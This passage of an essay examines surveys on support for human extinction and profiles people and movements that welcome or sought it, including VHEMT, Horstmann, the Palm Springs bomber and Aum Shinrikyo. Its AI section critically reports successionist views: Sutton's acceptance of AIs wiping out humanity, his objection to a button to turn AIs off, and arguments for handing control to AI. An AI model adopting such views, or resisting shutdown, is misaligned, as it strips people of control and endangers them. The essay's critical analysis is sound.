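Careless answers can also make unrelated opinions look closely connected. Suppose the same survey asks about a second opinion that 0.5 per cent of people hold and that has nothing to do with the first. About 75 of the 300 random clickers will say yes to both questions, while hardly any of the careful people will. As a result, 38 per cent of those who say yes to the first question will also say yes to the second, compared with 1.3 per cent of those who say no to the first.

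This is a reason to be cautious about studies that link one unpopular attitude with another, such as the need for chaos with a willingness to make others suffer. It probably doesn't explain all of the results from German-speaking participants, since so few of them failed the checks and some of the correlations were large. But it could make a modest correlation look stronger than it is, or produce one where there is none.

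#### People who hide what they think

Surveys can also undercount the people who really want humanity to end, because some may not want to tell a polling company. To measure embarrassing opinions without making anyone reveal their own, researchers sometimes give people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. Half of the participants see the embarrassing statement as well, and the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it.

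This method is far too imprecise to measure rare views. If people's totals typically vary by about one statement, a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Estimating a rate of 0.5 per cent to within half a point would require more than 300,000 people in each group.

### Whether anyone has a sound estimate

None of these surveys provides a sound estimate of how many people want humanity to end. The closest figures come from Coleman and colleagues, who found that between 6.5 and 9.1 per cent of people in their three samples called extinction good. Some of these answers could have been careless. People had three options, so about a third of random answers would have been "good", and at least a fifth of each sample would have had to answer at random to produce the whole figure. That seems like a lot, so some people probably meant it. But it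 would take far fewer people choosing "good" as a joke to produce the same figure.

We can't tell how many people want extinction to happen, even from the sincere answers. Someone might think it would be good for other animals and still hope to have grandchildren. Others might welcome extinction if people gradually stopped having children but be horrified if people were killed.

A better survey would define extinction precisely and ask separately whether it would be good, whether people want it, and whether they would do anything to bring it about. It would sample the whole population at random, include questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer yes, and contact people again later to see whether they gave the same answers and could explain them. The Oregon Research Institute project, which the US National Science Foundation is funding until April 2028, is meant to do some of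 this. It will combine nationally representative surveys with focus groups and with interviews about how people understand the questions. If well below 1 per cent of people sincerely want humanity to end, a survey of 2,000 would include only a handful of them. The interviews may then be more useful than the percentages, because someone would have to talk to those people to find out what they meant.

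## People and movements that have accepted or sought humanity's end

A few people have explained at length why they would welcome humanity's end, and some have acted on their reasons. Les Knight, a substitute teacher from Portland, Oregon, is the best known of those who reject violence. In 1991 he named the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement and began publishing its newsletter, which asked readers to have no children. The movement's slogan is "May we live long and die out".

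### Dying out for the sake of other species

Knight became an environmentalist as a student in the 1970s, began to blame overpopulation for most of the planet's troubles, and had a vasectomy at 25. He joined a group that wanted to stop population growth, but later decided that stopping growth would not be enough. He thought that even people who had learned to live sustainably might return to their old habits.

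Knight's main concern is the species that humans drive to extinction. He ranks humans below other organisms, whereas Paul Taylor gave them equal worth, and he says that the works of Shakespeare and Einstein "can't hold a candle to a tiger". He also argues that having no children prevents human suffering, and gives the example of children who die of preventable causes. But that example seems a better argument for preventing the deaths. Anyone who cared mainly about suffering would also want to consider how tigers' prey suffer before preferring a world of tigers to a world of people.

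The movement rejects compulsory population control and mass suicide, and supports only contraception and self-restraint. Besides his moral objection, Knight doubts that force could keep the population down for long, since humanity has recovered from terrible wars, famines and epidemics.

The same reasoning counts against his own method. Suppose 99 per cent of people stopped having children. Once they had died of old age, about 80 million people would remain, as many as survive the smaller of Parfit's two wars. If their numbers then grew by 1 per cent a year, there would be 8 billion people again after about 460 years. Voluntary extinction requires practically everyone to agree, and their few remaining children to agree later. Knight admits the movement will probably fail, but thinks trying is the only moral option. His choice still makes some sense, because a smaller population might do less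 damage for a few centuries.

Critics have mostly objected that extinction is unnecessary. The journalist Sheldon Richman argued that people can change their behaviour and solve the problems Knight describes, and Alan Weisman, author of *The World Without Us*, suggested a limit of one child per family. Brian Bethune of *Maclean's* magazine questioned Knight's promise that the last people would live in something like the Garden of Eden. He suspected that they would lose the will to live, much as Scheffler predicts.

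Nobody knows how many people share Knight's view. The movement keeps no list of members. Its mailing list had just under 400 subscribers in 1995 and 230 six years later, but it probably includes some curious readers and misses many sympathisers. Knight speaks of "millions of people", but he counts everyone who agrees with him, which must include people who have never heard of him. The psychologist James Ormrod, who profiled the group, found that some people who considered themselves members did not support extinction and agreed only that people should stop having children.

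### Horstmann's case for nuclear war

In *The Beast* (*Das Untier*, 1983), the German literary scholar Ulrich Horstmann argued that humanity should destroy itself with its nuclear weapons rather than decline gradually. The book appeared while huge crowds in West Germany were protesting against new nuclear missiles.

The beast of the title is humanity. Horstmann describes history as a slaughterhouse. He says people have never stopped arming themselves, and concludes that the species has always been heading towards its own annihilation. He asks readers to look at humanity as if they were fleeing from it, an attitude he calls "anthropofugal". Schopenhauer had thought it would have been better if the earth had been as lifeless as the moon. Horstmann wanted people to make it so, because he thought the world would regain the peace of inorganic matter only once life was gone.

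Horstmann's argument has obvious problems. If history is bad because of its slaughter, a nuclear war would be the worst example. R. N. Smart's world-exploder, by contrast, had a weapon that killed painlessly. Horstmann could answer that a nuclear war would be the last slaughter, but it would probably leave much of life on earth, including animals that suffer, and perhaps some people. The claim that humanity is bound to destroy itself also gives no one a reason to want that outcome.

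Some critics read the book as a bitter satire on the arms race. He expressed the same disgust with the world in his later books, which makes that reading less likely, though it doesn't show that he would have launched a missile. The book did his career no lasting harm. He received the Kleist Prize, a major German literary award, in 1988 after the writer Günter Kunert nominated him, and he became a professor at the University of Giessen in 1991.

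### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed the bomber, 25-year-old Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Raza and Tucker (2025), in *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'*, report that the clinic had no patients that day and that all the embryos there survived. Akil Davis, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, called the attack "an intentional act of terrorism".

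Davis spoke of the bomber's "nihilistic ideations", and the local US Attorney called his message "anti-pro-life", though the Washington Times (2025) explains that the "pro-lifers" he attacked were apparently not opponents of abortion. An FBI spokesperson said investigators believed his motive was antinatalism, on the ground that nobody consents to being born. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites another reason from the FBI's account of his writings, that having children exposes more people to suffering and death. There was also a personal element. In an audio recording described in the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Suspect in Palm Springs Bombing Died in Blast, Officials Say* (2025), a man says he is going to bomb a fertility clinic because he is angry.

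The bomber called himself a promortalist. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) distinguishes promortalism from antinatalism and efilism. Efilists, who take their name from "life" spelled backwards, want all sentient life to end. Promortalists, as Baumgartner defines them, add that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner than later, whether or not they choose to. Philosophers often use "promortalism" more narrowly, for the claim that death is better for people than continued life. That claim does not by itself imply that killing is permissible.

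Baumgartner places the attack in the category American investigators call nihilistic violent extremism, alongside online groups that admire school shooters. But he also cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who points out that efilism isn't nihilism, because efilists believe they have a moral duty to end suffering. Someone who thought nothing mattered would have no reason to object to births, but the bomber seems to have thought that suffering and consent mattered a great deal.

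By those standards the attack was indefensible. The four people he injured had not consented to it, and it caused the kind of suffering he said he wanted to prevent. It also could hardly have reduced the number of births, since about 130 million babies are born worldwide each year.

David Benatar's arguments do not support the bombing, because he holds that people who already exist have a strong interest in continuing to live. Baumgartner notes that Benatar expressed disdain for the fascist elements of the antinatalist movement in a 2021 interview, four years before the attack. Baumgartner still thinks that in some parts of the internet, a philosophical critique of having children has become a justification for killing. The bomber left links to antinatalist and efilist material, along with a transcript of videos by a mass murderer. Many people have read Benatar without hurting anyone, and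 the material shows what the bomber had been reading, but not whether it made him violent or whether he was looking for a theory to fit his anger.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the hope of renewal

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Their leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted that Aum's followers would survive a catastrophic world war and then build a better society. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members, called his book about the group *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999).

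Aum's violence therefore had a very different purpose from the Palm Springs bombing. Like many Buddhists, Aum taught that ordinary life is full of suffering, but it also promised living people a way out. Asahara taught that killing someone could even benefit them by sending their soul to a better rebirth. A follower who believed this would not have seen murder as ending a person's existence, let alone wanted everyone's existence to end.

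The group also had a more ordinary motive. Its leaders apparently hoped the attack would stop an imminent police raid on its premises. Most of its roughly 10,000 followers in Japan knew nothing about the plan. A group like this could still endanger humanity's survival, because an attempt to kill most people and spare a few might end up killing everyone.

### Giving way to machines

Some people who work on AI or invest in it are also hopeful about what would come after us. They expect machines to surpass humans and think this could be good, even if eventually no humans were left. The most prominent is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025.

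#### Sutton's argument

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued in four steps that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed us. First, no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should go. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

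Patel accepted all four steps. But they show at most that succession will happen, and a person could accept them and still dread it. Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming succession. Humans, animals and plants make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers could understand an artificial mind and improve it. He regards the arrival of designed minds as one of the four great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

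This may be true of some future AI, but developers only partly understand today's systems, because they train them on data rather than design their thoughts. It is also unclear why a new stage of the universe should be better, since a planet of identical machines that felt nothing would also be new.

Sutton told Patel that it is up to us whether to think of AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human. He also said that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should have asked what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast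 With Richard Sutton*, a critical response on LessWrong, credits him with insisting that futures dominated by AI could be good or bad and that people should choose carefully between them.

He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If succession is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people agree to it. And if nobody can speak for humanity as a whole, as he claims in his first step, nobody can consent on its behalf.

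#### Succession and killing

Someone can accept that AIs will one day run the world without accepting that they may kill us. Humans might live on comfortably under their rule, gradually have fewer children, or turn themselves into something else. According to the extracts from David A. Price's *Wall Street Journal* essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought wiping out humanity would be OK if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

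Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* cites Price's essay as its source, but the headline goes too far. Sutton spoke openly, and he said what he would accept under a certain condition, not what he hoped for. Still, his answer goes well beyond approving of voluntary change. People who want to live would have grounds to object to being killed, even if their killers were interesting.

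Sutton compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. The comparison supports him only up to a point, because parents expect their children to outlive them and make their own decisions but don't agree to let their children kill them. Patel used the same comparison to argue for giving AIs good values before they have power. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. If he is right, that may be a reason not to build them, since not building them would also avoid enslaving them.

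#### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Page said that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. When Musk worried that digital minds might destroy what people care about, Page called him "speciesist" for treating some forms of life as inferior only because they were made of silicon. Slashdot's summary dates the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out, but other accounts say 2015. Page's exact view is uncertain because the story comes from his contemporaries and not from a statement of his own.

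Price says such remarks rest on the idea that consciousness has the same worth in silicon as in a brain. A person could accept this and still oppose replacing humans. If a digital mind and a human matter equally, killing the human to make room for the digital mind is no better than killing one human to make room for another. The case for replacement needs another reason to favour the machines, such as their greater number, happiness or intelligence. Someone who judges outcomes by total wellbeing might accept number or happiness as a reason, but then faces Knutsson's objection about replacing people with happier ones. Price thinks that appealing to intelligence comes close to saying that might makes right.

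It also matters whether the machines would be conscious. If only experiences have value, a world of unconscious machines would have no value, however intelligent they were.

Musk's position has become harder to describe. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people, including the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying, took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. They may be right, since a bootloader has no further use once the main system is running. But we can't tell from one sentence whether people would still be around, or whether he would mind if they weren't.

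#### A worthy successor

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has made succession an explicit goal. A June 2025 report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted describes a symposium he held called "Worthy Successor", his term for an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He told the reporter that the event was not about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) "that eternally serves as a tool for humanity".

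The word "worthy" makes his view more cautious than it may sound, because it implies that an unworthy successor would be a disaster. But worthiness would be hard to judge. An AI that had learned to please its makers might seem wise to them, and if they were wrong, they could not take back control. People would also disagree about what makes a successor worthy, for the same reasons they disagree about the value of human lives.

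The British cosmologist Martin Rees, a guest on Faggella's podcast, shows that this view can coexist with a strong wish to avoid extinction. The episode *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", discusses his belief that humanity is a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence. Rees also helped to found a research centre at Cambridge that studies how to prevent human extinction. These positions are consistent because a pandemic that killed everyone next year would leave no successors.

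Others in the industry accept AI rule without enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to govern humanity permanently. He said this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was "much better" than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. Unlike those who welcome extinction, he accepts the loss of human control partly because he wants people to survive.

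Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give ultimate control to an AI. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo, a critic of the idea, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo's figure is an impression rather than a survey result, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before publishing her essay. Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams disputes this, citing Amodei's writing and statements by other leaders of the company. Even if Williams and Teslo are both right, the dispute is about who should be in charge, and people on either side can want humanity to survive.

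### Thiel's hesitation

In June 2025 Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then said he didn't know. When Douthat remarked on the long hesitation, Thiel said many other questions were implicit in this one. Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, finds Thiel's next remark more revealing. Thiel said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares this with the ambitions of twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to favour some groups within the human species, and considers it more radical because the result would no longer be human in the present sense. The comparison is a fair warning about people who think they know which kinds of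 human are better, but it is less fair if Thiel meant that people should be free to change themselves, since the worst eugenic policies were forced on their victims.

Other writers interpreted the pause differently. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* says that of course Thiel wants humanity to survive, and connects his hesitation with his belief that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrant who promises safety. Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* argues that his intelligence is not reassuring and that how coolly he discussed the most important questions of human existence is disturbing.

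A pause is poor evidence of a wish for extinction, particularly when the person then says yes. But it does show why the question is difficult for someone who hopes that people will become immortal and very unlike us. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that journalists pay too much attention to people who want AI to replace us, and too little to those who want humans to transform themselves into posthumans who would then take over. Torres counts both groups as favouring extinction. Many in the second group would say they want to survive by changing. If everyone chose to change, nobody would have died, but if only the rich could change and the new species pushed everyone else aside, those people could reasonably say they had been replaced.

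### Comparing the reasons

Torres has spent years collecting cases of people who wished for humanity's destruction. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, asked who would destroy humanity if they had the means, and included negative utilitarians among the possible culprits. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, added that people's aims are largely separate from their motives, so a shared grievance doesn't imply a shared aim, or vice versa. These aims include killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, setting off an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction.

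One way to compare the motives in the cases above is to ask whether each would survive if human lives were much happier.

| Case | Main reason | If human lives were very happy | Would people be killed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight's movement | Harm to other species | The reason would remain, unless people also did less harm | No |
| Horstmann | A history of endless slaughter | Most of the reason would disappear | Yes, everyone |
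| Palm Springs bomber | Suffering, and birth without consent | Only the point about consent would remain | Yes |
| Aum Shinrikyo | A better society after the catastrophe | The religious reason could remain | Yes, but believers would survive |
| Sutton | More capable minds and a better universe | The reason would remain, though he might be less open to change | Not if change is voluntary, but he might accept it |
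| Faggella | A wiser intelligence to guide life's future | The reason would remain | Not necessarily |

Only Horstmann and the bomber relied mainly on the claim that human life is bad, so better evidence of human happiness would answer them but hardly affect the others' arguments. An answer to Knight would have to show that people can live without destroying other species, or that people matter more than he thinks. An answer to Sutton and Faggella would have to explain why a successor might be worse than us, or why humans have a claim to continue even if the successor would be better. The table also shows that peaceful and violent people can share a reason. Benatar and the bomber both appealed to suffering and to the fact that nobody chooses to be born, but Benatar thinks that killing wrongs its victims.

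These cases are a poor sample of everyone who has wished for humanity's end. Knutsson made this point about a list of people who had expressed "omnicidal urges" (a desire to kill everyone). Such a list leaves out people who keep the desire to themselves, and people whose moral theory implies that killing everyone would be right but who have never said so. It can also include people who said it for effect, as some critics thought Horstmann had. Journalists and scholars are more likely to notice violent or very wealthy people than others with the same views, so the known cases probably make such views look more violent and glamorous than they are.

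They also do not show how common the views are. If one adult in a million sincerely wanted humanity to end, there would be nearly 6,000 such people worldwide. We would probably know the names of only a few, even if there were ten times as many. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears at AI conferences and dinners that humans should get out of the way. He thinks that few people believe this, but that they hold positions "of great influence". His impression is useful because he knows the field, but he has heard only from people who talk about the view in those settings.

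The number of people with such a wish is also a poor measure of the danger. Knight's movement could grow a thousandfold without killing anyone, while a small group with a sufficiently destructive weapon could kill millions, though most attacks on that scale would not cause extinction. The people most likely to cause extinction may not even want it. The dictators who killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century wanted to rule or remake the world, and they needed subjects. Torres's 2023 paper discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom", which concerns who would be most responsible if a catastrophe happened. It might be a government that kept its missiles on alert or a company that took a risk for profit, even though neither wanted humanity to end.
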